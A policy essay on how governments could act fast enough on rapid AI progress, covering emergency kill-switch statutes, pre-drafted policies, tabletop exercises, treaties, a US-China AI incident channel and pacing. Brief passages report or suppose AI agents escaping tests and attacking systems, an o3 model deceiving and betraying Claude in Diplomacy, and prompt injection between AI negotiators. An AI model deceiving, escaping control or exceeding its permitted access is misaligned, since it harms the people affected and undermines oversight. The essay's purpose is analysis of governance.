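Human reluctance helped save South Korea's democracy in December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late in the evening and sent troops to the National Assembly, but many soldiers and police held back, and 190 of the 300 members got into the chamber. About two and a half hours after the declaration, they voted unanimously to end martial law, and before dawn Yoon agreed to lift it. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it credited the resistance of citizens and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

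AI systems that controlled drones or drew up arrest lists would not hold back unless somebody had built them to refuse unlawful orders. Posner and Vermeule's defence of a strong executive is also weaker in that case, because it relies on politics to restrain a president whom the law cannot restrain, and politics restrains him less if he needs fewer people's help. In Seoul, officials' hesitation gave the legislature time to vote, though an advocate of fast government might see such hesitation as one more delay for AI to remove.

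This argument is about what AI might do, and no leader has yet seized power this way. But an emergency statute could make such a seizure easier, because it combines a legal reason to act alone with pressure to act fast. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law, telling the public how developers have instructed them to behave, and giving citizens access to AI that can detect and contest abuses.

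### What a safer emergency power would contain

The Korean Assembly was also able to end martial law because the constitution lets a simple majority do so and obliges the president to comply. The US Congress cannot copy this after *Chadha*, but it can come close by making emergencies expire unless it approves them. A president who wants to keep an emergency will sign the resolution extending it, and he can no longer use his veto to prolong one that Congress wants to end.

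*Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a bill that would have ended every national emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A newer bill before the U.S. Congress would allow 20 days, counting only days on which each chamber meets. If a chamber meets 150 days a year, 20 meeting days take about seven weeks on average, and they could take months if the president declared the emergency at the start of a recess. An AI statute should therefore count calendar days.

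Congress could build a similar limit into a kill switch and add conditions that deal with the other objections:

| Day | Condition | Objection it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The statute names the actions an official may order, including a halt to training and internal use | Courts may not find so large a power in general words |
| 0 | An independent body has to agree to a full shutdown, but not to milder measures | The secretary may invent a pretext |
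| 0 | The order covers every system with the same fault | The government may favour one company |
| 2 | The secretary gives Congress the evidence and publishes the reasons | Nobody outside the executive can judge the emergency |
| 7 | The order ends if the secretary has not answered the company's petition | Officials gain from silence |
| 30 | A court rules, and the government compensates the company if the order was unlawful | A company may win its case too late |
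| 60 | The order ends unless both chambers extend it by a majority, without a filibuster | Emergencies last for decades |
| 120, 180 and every 60 days after | Extensions need 60%, then 70%, then 80% | Legislators get used to an emergency |

The second condition is the hardest to meet in the United States. The Federal Reserve's governors serve 14-year terms, which gives them some independence from the president, but no comparable body exists for AI. Since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court has also limited Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal.

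A law could also keep people in the chain of command by requiring a named official to sign each order and barring the government from using AI to enforce one without human approval. The Kill Switch Act already leaves the shutdown itself to the company's staff, who could refuse a plainly illegal order. They could also refuse a justified one, leaving the government with only fines and the courts to enforce it.

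The independent body's agreement is the only check that could delay the first order, because the others apply once the order is in force. The Federal Reserve's experience in March 2020 suggests that getting this agreement would take days at most. But an order that expires without a vote would also expire if Congress failed to meet. If an emergency came during a recess like the House's long break before the 2026 elections, congressional leaders would have to call members back.

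## Policy options drafted before they are needed

When leaders call Congress back from recess, members need something to vote on. A pre-drafted option is a policy text written before a crisis, and it binds no one until a person or body with authority adopts it. Suppose the transport agency wrote a bill taking driverless trucks off mountain roads and kept it ready. Unlike the crash-rate trigger, the bill would have no effect until Congress passed it, and Congress could amend or ignore it.

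A policy drafted in advance leaves all power with the people in office when the crisis comes, so it avoids the complaint that earlier voters bind later ones. But it saves much less time than an automatic trigger, because it removes only the days officials would spend writing. Legislators still have to debate the text, unless they have already done so, and vote on it.

### The memo behind the 2008 bank rescue

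In February 2008, as American banks lost money on mortgages, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff to work out emergency options with the Federal Reserve. Swagel (2009), then a Treasury economist, writes that he and his colleague Neel Kashkari took a memo through more than a dozen versions that March and April. They named it "Break the Glass" after emergency fire alarms, as Bank Director's *Break the Glass* explains. Under its four options, the government could buy the banks' bad mortgage assets, insure them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages into loans that it guaranteed. Swagel and Kashkari had a $500 billion fund in mind.

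All four options needed new powers from Congress, but the Treasury did not ask for them, so Congress never debated the memo. Swagel thought it unimaginable that Congress would approve such a fund while the economy was still growing. *Recapitalizing the Banking System*, by Jester, Nason and Norton (2018), who also worked on the rescue at the Treasury, adds that officials feared a refusal from Congress might set off the collapse they were trying to prevent.

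The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15. Within days, investors were pulling their money out of funds that lent to ordinary companies. Treasury staff spent the night of September 17 on calls with the Federal Reserve, discussing mainly the options in the memo. Paulson chose to buy the bad assets. He told congressional leaders on September 18 and sent them the three-page, $700 billion request two days later.

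Share prices fell by almost 9% on the day the House rejected the bill, by 228 votes to 205. On October 3 the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171. By then the Treasury already doubted its own plan. To buy the assets it would have to hold auctions for more than 20,000 mortgage securities, and its advisers expected even small tests to take until December. Buying shares was simpler and did more for each dollar, because a bank can lend $8 to $12 for every dollar of new capital.

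The law allowed the change because its definition of "troubled assets" also covered any financial instrument whose purchase the secretary, after consulting the chairman of the Federal Reserve, considered necessary for financial stability. On October 13 the heads of the nine largest banks agreed to sell shares to the government, and in November Paulson called off the asset purchases.

| Stage in 2008 | Dates | Days |
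|---|---|---|
| Lehman's failure to the written request | September 15 to 20 | 5 |
| Request to law | September 20 to October 3 | 13 |
| Law to the share purchases | October 3 to 13 | 10 |

The memo helped mostly in the first stage, because officials had compared the options months before they had to pick one. It probably saved them some days there, but it did little to shorten the other 23. Congress still had to bargain over executive pay, oversight and what taxpayers would get in return. The Treasury had also planned to buy shares on the same terms as private investors, which was no use once private investors had disappeared. Its staff started on new terms almost from scratch and had a finished text in four days.

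The memo also did not prepare members of Congress for the vote. They approved a plan to buy assets, and ten days later the Treasury was buying banks' shares. Swagel insists that this was not a bait and switch. He argues that Paulson meant to buy assets and would not have won a single House Republican vote for a plan that looked like nationalising the banks. But Jester and colleagues report that before the final vote Paulson had told President Bush that share purchases would probably be necessary. If the four options had been public since April, members could have debated share purchases before the vote. But they might have ruled them out, and bank customers might have panicked sooner.

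### Old proposals, living wills and secret orders

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Justice Department had a proposal ready within about a week, partly because it included powers that the government had previously sought without success. One provision lets investigators search a home and tell the owner later. Senators had put a similar provision into a bill against methamphetamine two years earlier, but it failed in the House.

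Old drafts were only part of the reason Congress moved so fast. The House Judiciary Committee worked on its own version and approved it 36 to 0, but on October 12 House leaders replaced it with a text closer to the Senate's. The House passed that text the same day, before most members could have read it. Congress put an expiry date on many of the new surveillance powers, but not on the delayed-notice searches. The power to conduct these searches had been proposed before the crisis, and investigators used it mostly for its original purpose. From 2006 to 2009, they obtained more than 1,600 warrants for such searches in drug cases and 15 in terrorism cases.

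Bank resolution plans, often called living wills, get far more scrutiny. The Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to explain how they could go through bankruptcy without bringing down the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation review the plans and can demand changes. In April 2016 they jointly rejected plans from five of the eight largest American banks. Those eight now file every two years, alternating between full and shorter plans, and publish part of each plan.

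Officials can still decide not to use a reviewed plan. Swiss regulators had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse when the bank failed in March 2023. The government judged that carrying it out would be too dangerous for other banks, and over a weekend it used emergency powers to arrange a sale to the bank's rival UBS. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, later concluded that resolution would have been feasible.

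Presidential emergency action documents receive the least scrutiny. These are orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that officials write in advance for a president to sign in a catastrophe. The practice began in the Eisenhower administration's planning for nuclear war. Several dozen exist today, all secret, and no administration has released one. The public knows about them from budget requests and old planning papers, which show that early versions provided for censoring the press and detaining people considered dangerous. Congress does not routinely see the documents. A president could therefore issue an order that no legislator, judge or outside lawyer had examined, when they would have the least time to object.

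### What AI changes

Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, including those that cause large job losses, international instability or loss of control over AI. AI would make such plans easy to write, and it could also update them whenever the facts changed, check them against existing law and look for loopholes. A government could easily have a draft for every emergency its staff could think of, and choosing among the drafts would become the slow part.

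Suppose one agency keeps 200 drafts and another keeps five, each 6,000 words long. Every member of the responsible committee reads every draft at 240 words a minute. The committee gives each draft one three-hour public hearing and has time for 20 hearings a year.

| | 200 drafts | 5 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Time for AI to write them | 4.4 hours | 7 minutes |
| Reading time for each member | 83 hours | 2 hours |
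| Hearing time | 600 hours | 15 hours |
| Time until the last hearing | 10 years | 3 months |

Nobody will vet the 200 drafts, and an unvetted draft is of very little use once AI can write a new one in 80 seconds. Having all 200 ready saves at most 4.4 hours, the time AI would need to write them again. The five vetted drafts could save days, because the committee has already had some of the arguments. If those arguments would take ten days in a crisis, and one of the five drafts would fit in three out of ten emergencies, the vetted drafts save an average of three days per emergency.

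That estimate overstates the value of the small set of vetted drafts, because opponents can reopen an argument they lost in a hearing, and new members may never have heard it. Officials can also use the 200 drafts to see which emergencies would require a new law. Still, the comparison suggests that legislators should spend their time vetting a few texts and let staff keep the rest as notes.

Five drafts could fit more emergencies if each left a few marked blanks, such as which systems a halt covers and for how long. The committee could vet the text and the permitted range for each blank. In a crisis, AI could fill in the blanks, and ordinary document-comparison software could confirm that nothing else had changed. This would be safer than writing the drafts broadly, as Congress did with its definition of troubled assets, because a broad draft leaves the choice to an official and so becomes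 another delegated emergency power.

AI advisers may not help much with choosing between options. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a war game about Taiwan in which a team of people and an AI system each played the US National Security Council. Every turn, the AI recommended a long list of actions covering nearly every angle, while the people made large decisions about the few issues they thought most pressing. A minister given the AI's list would still have had to decide what mattered. The people were also more willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively. This was a single game, so these differences may not hold for other models or players.

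### What tabletop exercises have found

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials in an invented crisis and talk through what they would do. Together, the exercises on fast AI progress suggest that officials lose time working out what is happening, and drafting policies in advance does not fix that delay.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that the research organisation RAND ran four times in 2025. In each two-hour session, ten or more analysts and current and former officials played the president's senior security advisers. They learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, they heard that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading through computer systems worldwide.

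The players found it hard to choose among the courses of action their imaginary staffs had prepared. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to move forces quickly to deter it elsewhere. If an AI system had gone rogue, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible. They also wanted a detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected machines, and thought the United States had not done the work to produce one. They did agree on some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications. Those steps are the best candidates for early drafting, since officials could adopt them before they knew who was behind the attack.

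*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions with 15 to 20 senior officials each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the state had funded the model's developer. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. These officials needed a trigger and independent information more than another draft policy. A draft also would not have removed the embarrassment of acting against a company that their own government had backed.

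Other games are set further in the future. In Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, players run states and AI companies racing to build transformative AI. Its organisers have seen sudden crises change the course of a game. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs an exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant who played a rogue AI describes about a dozen people around a table. Two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one represented everyone working on AI safety.

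Games like these are useful for discovering problems, but they are weak evidence about how fast governments decide. Two people playing the White House can settle on a policy in minutes. They face no House of Representatives that could reject it and have no agency lawyers or public to persuade, so the game leaves out most of the human steps that are supposed to be slow. The RAND exercises also stopped at advice to the president.

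### The dangers of a ready text

Whoever writes the draft has power over the result. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how much a person gains from making a take-it-or-leave-it offer when the alternative is bad. In the earlier example of AI rules ranked from 0 to 10, the president most wanted a 1 but would accept anything up to 7 because of a crisis. The Senate most wanted a 5 and would also accept a 7. An agency with the only finished text can therefore offer a 7 and probably get it, though both the Senate and the president would prefer a 5.

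A rival draft gives legislators an alternative to a pre-drafted option. AI makes drafting easy enough for any committee minority or campaign group to write one, but legislators also need a chance to vote on it. In October 2001, the House Judiciary Committee had its own version of the Patriot Act, which made little difference once the House leadership had replaced it. Congress could guarantee the minority party a vote on one alternative whenever leaders bring up a pre-drafted option under expedited rules.

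Plans also become outdated. Kashkari and Swagel sized their $500 billion fund when analysts expected American financial institutions to lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. By October the Treasury faced an estimated $2 trillion of distressed assets. Plans for AI would become outdated faster. If capabilities double every four months, a year-old draft was written for systems an eighth as capable as current ones. A two-year cycle like that of the largest banks would leave a 64-fold gap.

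Each draft could expire after a set period, such as six months. AI could find the passages that new facts had made outdated, and the committee would hold a new hearing only on substantive changes. Bills already lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, which helps because newly elected members should hear the arguments for themselves.

A third worry is that officials with a ready text will look for an occasion to use it. The delayed-notice searches seem to be an example, and even Swagel doubted that Congress could create the bank fund in the spring of 2008 without the Treasury immediately spending from it. Publishing the draft early lets opponents object while people are calm. Limiting the powers to the intended emergency and ending them on a fixed date would also help.

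But publication has risks. The Treasury had good reason to fear a panic in 2008, and an AI company that read a draft plan to halt large training runs might rush to start a run. Attackers could also learn which networks the government would cut off first. Living wills offer a workable compromise, since part of each is public and regulators see the rest. A government could publish the legal text of an AI plan and show the operational details only to the committees that oversee it. The same committees could review the president's secret emergency documents, which would cause very little delay because those documents already exist.

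Legislators could also rehearse negotiating and voting on the drafts. RAND designed its exercises to last two hours and need no preparation so that it could repeat them with many groups. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants in all. At 12 people a session, 45 sessions would cover all 535 members of Congress. Members should bargain over the actual drafts and then vote, which the existing exercises do not include. If many of them voted no, the drafters would have months to find out why, whereas in 2008 the Treasury had four days between the House's rejection of the bailout bill and the vote that passed the law.

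## Agreements between states

Members of Congress can bargain over a draft in one building, and a majority can bind everyone else. A treaty, however, has to satisfy every state whose participation matters, because a government that dislikes it can stay out. The diplomats negotiating it also take instructions from home.

Suppose the United States and Mexico want common rules for driverless trucks that cross their border. The American negotiator arrives with a position that several departments have cleared. When Mexico proposes something new, such as a joint crash database, she has to ask Washington, and the same departments have to agree again. If 15 proposals go beyond one side's instructions and the capitals answer them one at a time, taking a week for each, the answers take 15 weeks, even if AI drafts each one in a minute. Both countries then have to ratify the agreement, which for a formal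 treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the U.S. Senate. Rivals also need a way to check each other's compliance, and that can delay a deal longer than anything else.

### How long treaties take

| Treaty | Time to agree the text | Time from text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban (1963) | 10 days, after almost five years of failed talks on a full ban | 11 weeks |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban (1996) | 32 months | Still not in force after 30 years |
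| Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) | 4 years | 11 months |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | 3.5 years, without its annex | Not yet open for signature |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty shows that rival states can reach an agreement quickly once their leaders want one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had argued for years about the inspections needed to detect underground nuclear tests. In July 1963 they left underground tests out of the treaty, and their negotiators finished the text in ten days.

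The Paris Agreement took effect quickly because each country sets its own emissions target, so joining committed governments to little they had not chosen. Many leaders could also join without a hard vote at home. President Obama accepted it on his own authority in September 2016, on the same day as China. Because he had acted alone, a later president could reverse the decision, and the United States has since left the agreement, rejoined it and left again.

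The World Health Organization's (WHO) member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on May 20, 2025, according to WHO. Governments can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences, while developing countries fear handing over their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. In spring 2026 governments gave themselves another year. They met again in July, September and November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target. By then the process will have lasted almost five and a half years, and 60 countries will still have to ratify the agreement before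 it takes effect.

Requiring 60 ratifications is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose each state takes between six months and four years to ratify a treaty, with every length equally likely. If n states are trying to ratify and the treaty needs k of them, the expected wait in years is:

0.5 + 3.5 × k/(n + 1)

A treaty that needs ratification by any 60 of WHO's 194 members takes about 1.6 years. A treaty between two states takes 2.8 years if both must ratify, because the slower one sets the date. A low threshold works when any 60 countries will do, but an agreement on advanced AI would need particular countries, above all the United States and China. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same problem, because 44 named states must ratify it and some of them, including the United States and China, never have.

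### Four ways to bind states sooner

Governments have found several ways around these delays, all of which move the moment of consent.

The first is tacit acceptance, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO) uses for its main convention on safety at sea. Under the 1960 version, two thirds of the member governments had to accept each amendment explicitly. They adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none came into force, mostly because governments did not get around to accepting them. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment adopted by two thirds of an IMO committee takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the governments, or governments representing at least half of the world's merchant shipping, object. After the September 11 attacks, governments used this procedure to adopt a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it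 came into force in July 2004.

Tacit acceptance does more to prevent delays caused by neglect than delays caused by opposition. In October 2025 governments were about to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions under a similar procedure. The United States campaigned against it, and the governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members tighten the schedule for any listed chemical by an "adjustment". An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. If members can't reach consensus, it needs two thirds of the votes, with majorities among both developed and developing countries. In September 2007 members agreed to phase out one group of chemicals earlier, and the new schedule bound everyone by May 2008. Adding a new group of chemicals takes an amendment,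 which binds only the states that ratify it. The amendment on hydrofluorocarbons took 26 months to come into force, and the United States took six years to ratify it.

A treaty on AI could use both devices to update technical thresholds, which go out of date quickly. But if capabilities double every four months, they would grow fourfold in the eight months the 2007 adjustment took, and about 23-fold in 18 months, the usual minimum for a maritime amendment.

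Provisional application is faster because a government starts to follow a treaty before the treaty formally binds it. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14 and promised to apply it at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days. Inspectors arrived on October 1. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons again, so quick consent did not guarantee compliance. Provisional application is also meant to be temporary, but it can last for years. Russia provisionally applied an energy treaty for almost 15 years without its parliament ever ratifying it, and in 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion for breaching the treaty.

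The "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran was close to an automatic trigger. In July 2015 the Security Council endorsed a deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme and agreed to lift its earlier sanctions. If any participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, as they could with a vote to impose new sanctions. France, Germany and Britain reported a breach on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the 15 votes, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

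The UN Security Council originally took from 2006 to 2010 to adopt its sanctions on Iran. The snapback procedure restored them in law on schedule, but Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid, and sanctions are much weaker when two of the largest powers ignore them.

| Device | Who consents, and when | How a state gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance | Governments, when they join the convention; silence then counts as consent to each amendment | Object before the deadline, or leave the convention with a year's notice |
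| Adjustment | Governments, when they join the protocol; members then decide each change together | Only by leaving the protocol, with a year's notice |
| Provisional application | Usually the executive, before parliament has voted | Tell the other states that it won't ratify |
| Snapback | The Security Council, ten years before the sanctions returned | No state can opt out, but the right to trigger it would have lapsed in October 2025 |

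Parliaments lose the most control under provisional application, because ministers can bind a country before parliament has voted. Under tacit acceptance, a parliament can still object, but only if someone notices the amendment in time. AI could help by reading all treaty bodies' notices and warning legislators about the few that matter.

### What a hotline can do in hours

A crisis between states may leave no time even for these devices. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours in MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated version. In the real crisis, the US government needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it was working by the end of August. It carried written text, which gave each side time to translate and think.

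President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces had attacked the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Johnson told the Soviets that the aircraft were only going to investigate. A treaty could have set rules for later incidents, but Johnson needed a direct message to explain the flights while the aircraft were in the air.

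A channel for AI incidents could serve the same purpose. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital's computers in Shanghai. Within hours, US officials could tell Beijing that it was an accident, explain how to recognise and block the agent, and ask China not to retaliate. In RAND's exercise, players couldn't tell whether China or a rogue AI had attacked Los Angeles, and a call like this might have helped them find out. Such an incident is plausible. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

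The United States and China took almost three years to agree to set up an emergency channel for AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), President Xi Jinping supported the idea at the two countries' first high-level talks on AI dangers, near San Francisco in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that China tends to see American proposals for restrictions as "a trap". The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about an emergency channel revived only in May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments.

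On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the US and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise the channel in one sentence and don't define an incident. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

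The channel still lacked most of what it needed when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, still listed a direct channel among the dialogue's aims before he left. Both leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

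Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first has to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then need a common threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. The reporting rule could matter more than the channel, because the AI Kill Switch Act would give American companies 15 days to report an incident, and Washington can't warn Beijing until it knows about one.

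Communication between states also depends on somebody answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a hotline since 2008.

After Shenzhen, Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would deliberately protect a slow human step, and the two leaders reached it in an afternoon. But no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*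 (2026) in China's state-run Global Times. Neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. They would then satisfy the agreement by approving its recommendations without real review.

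### AI mediators and negotiators

Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, suggests in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance* using AI to find deals that people miss. Two companies or countries whose talks have stalled would each give a "mediator AI" their confidential information, with proof that it could not leak. The mediator would then propose the best compromise by criteria both sides had agreed on. Before using the mediator, each side would have its own AI systems search it for flaws. Brundage thinks such mediators could help countries negotiate AI safety agreements, though he calls the idea speculative.

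Suppose two rival states are negotiating inspections of each other's largest data centres. The first demands 12 a year but would settle for four. The second offers two but would accept six. Neither wants to reveal its limit, so they might trade small concessions for months. A mediator that knew both limits could immediately propose five.

Each side has an incentive to lie to the mediator. If the first claims to need at least five inspections, the midpoint rises to 5.5. If the first claims to need six and the second claims that it can accept only four, the mediator will report that no deal exists. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no procedure can ensure that a buyer and a seller with secret limits make every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Better AI doesn't change this result. A mediator could do better if it also saw evidence,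 such as each government's internal memos, but few governments would hand those over to a system that a rival had helped to choose.

Experiments show that AI agents can bargain on their own, at least in games. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other more than 180,000 times. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some competitors also used prompt injection, slipping instructions into a message to manipulate the AI that reads it. A foreign ministry would need to test its agents extensively before accepting that risk.

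Deception is a further problem. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had AI models play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. In one game OpenAI's o3 won over an opponent's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, by promising a shared victory that the rules didn't allow, and then betrayed it. Human players also deceive each other in this way. Neither experiment involved a government that would bear the consequences.

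How much time AI could save depends on why talks take so long. An AI mediator could save years if diplomats spend most of that time searching for a compromise, but the record suggests that they often don't. Negotiators wrote the 1963 test ban in ten days, after years of disagreement about inspections. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegations to the talks on the pandemic annex agreed in September 2026 that there was no reason to rush given the stakes. They gave WHO's staff until September 25, a week after the meeting closed, to circulate two discussion papers. AI could have drafted both the evening the meeting closed, but the next informal talks were not due until October 5 and the next formal ones until November 2.

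A mediator also has no authority to accept its own proposal. Governments could shorten the delay in approving a deal by giving negotiators a mandate in advance. If both legislatures had approved anything from four to six inspections, AI negotiators could settle on a number within minutes, and provisional application could put it into effect the same day. But the legislatures would have to either reveal their limits to the other side by debating them in public or exclude voters by debating them in secret. Even a good compromise doesn't ensure that each side will trust the other to keep it.

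### A norm against going first, and a year-long convention

One of Finnveden's global proposals for Forethought is a norm that would treat it as a grave violation for a company or country to start an intelligence explosion on its own, because doing so would probably leave all the others powerless. A country could go ahead only if somebody else had already started one or a majority of other nations agreed.

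The norm has a useful default because no explosion happens while diplomacy is slow, whereas delay on most treaties leaves the world without a rule. A country that wanted to start an explosion would need the consent of 97 of the other 192 members of the United Nations, and the others could block it by waiting.

The first exception is the norm's weak point, because judging whether a rival has "already started" requires data from inside its companies, and the threshold is unclear. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI did 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision. One government could call that ordinary automation and another the start of an explosion. If each suspected the other, both could claim the exception. The norm therefore needs the verification that Finnveden says is missing, and so does his proposed cap on technological and economic growth at five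 times the 2023 rate.

He also suggests promises that nobody can fully enforce. Congress could pass a law pledging that the United States won't use powerful AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, or guaranteeing them a say in decisions about the future. Such a law would avoid most of the delay described so far, because it needs no other country's consent. A later Congress could repeal it, but would have to do so openly.

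The most ambitious idea is a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, which would decide how to handle the rest of the intelligence explosion and what should follow it. Countries would get seats in proportion to population, and participants would use approval voting, supporting as many options as they like. India and China would each have more than 170 seats and the United States about 42, although American companies lead in AI. The US government seems very unlikely to accept that. According to VOA, Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

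Even if governments agreed to hold the convention, its first round would last a year, which might be too long. In the central estimate of Chan and colleagues, the pace of software progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. A first round that began on the first day of this acceleration would span 19 months' worth of progress at the starting pace, and one that began six months later would span about four years' worth. In the lower estimate, the pace takes five years to rise tenfold, and a round that began on the first day would span 13 months' worth. A year-long round would then be acceptable, but nobody would know beforehand which estimate was right.

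Large conferences can go faster. In 1945 about 850 delegates from 50 countries wrote the United Nations Charter in San Francisco in two months, and it came into force four months after they signed it. They started from a draft that the great powers had prepared the previous autumn, and those powers kept a veto. A convention on AI with the same timetable would still span about seven months' worth of progress in the central estimate if it opened on the first day of an explosion, and about 12 months' worth if it opened six months later. To keep the full year, governments would have to call the convention before the explosion began, while many of them still doubted that one was coming.

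## Slowing AI development so that institutions can keep up

Pacing means deliberately limiting the rate of AI development so that safeguards and institutions can keep up. It extends the deadline for decisions, whereas the remedies so far change how institutions make them. If the explosion went more slowly, governments could call the convention late and still give it a full year.

Pacing slows development throughout, whereas a ban forbids a kind of system indefinitely and a one-off pause delays development that then continues as fast as before. In the ten years of the compressed century, Americans choose a president only twice. A one-year pause at the start would delay the changes by a year but leave them just as close together. Development at half the speed would spread them over 20 years and give voters five presidential elections.

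A pause can help a government that needs a few more months to finish one law. It does little for an office that receives more cases every year than it can settle, because cases soon start arriving at the old rate again.

### What companies and legislators have proposed

An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Under his proposal, training and technical progress would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He argues for acting now because AI's growing ability to build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm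 could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks before they train or internally use a new frontier model, submit to outside tests and audits, and give evaluators nearly the access that employees have. The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block models that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but does not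 say where to set them.

Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues and that the company will wait longer if its security and safety work isn't ready in January. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to keep them.

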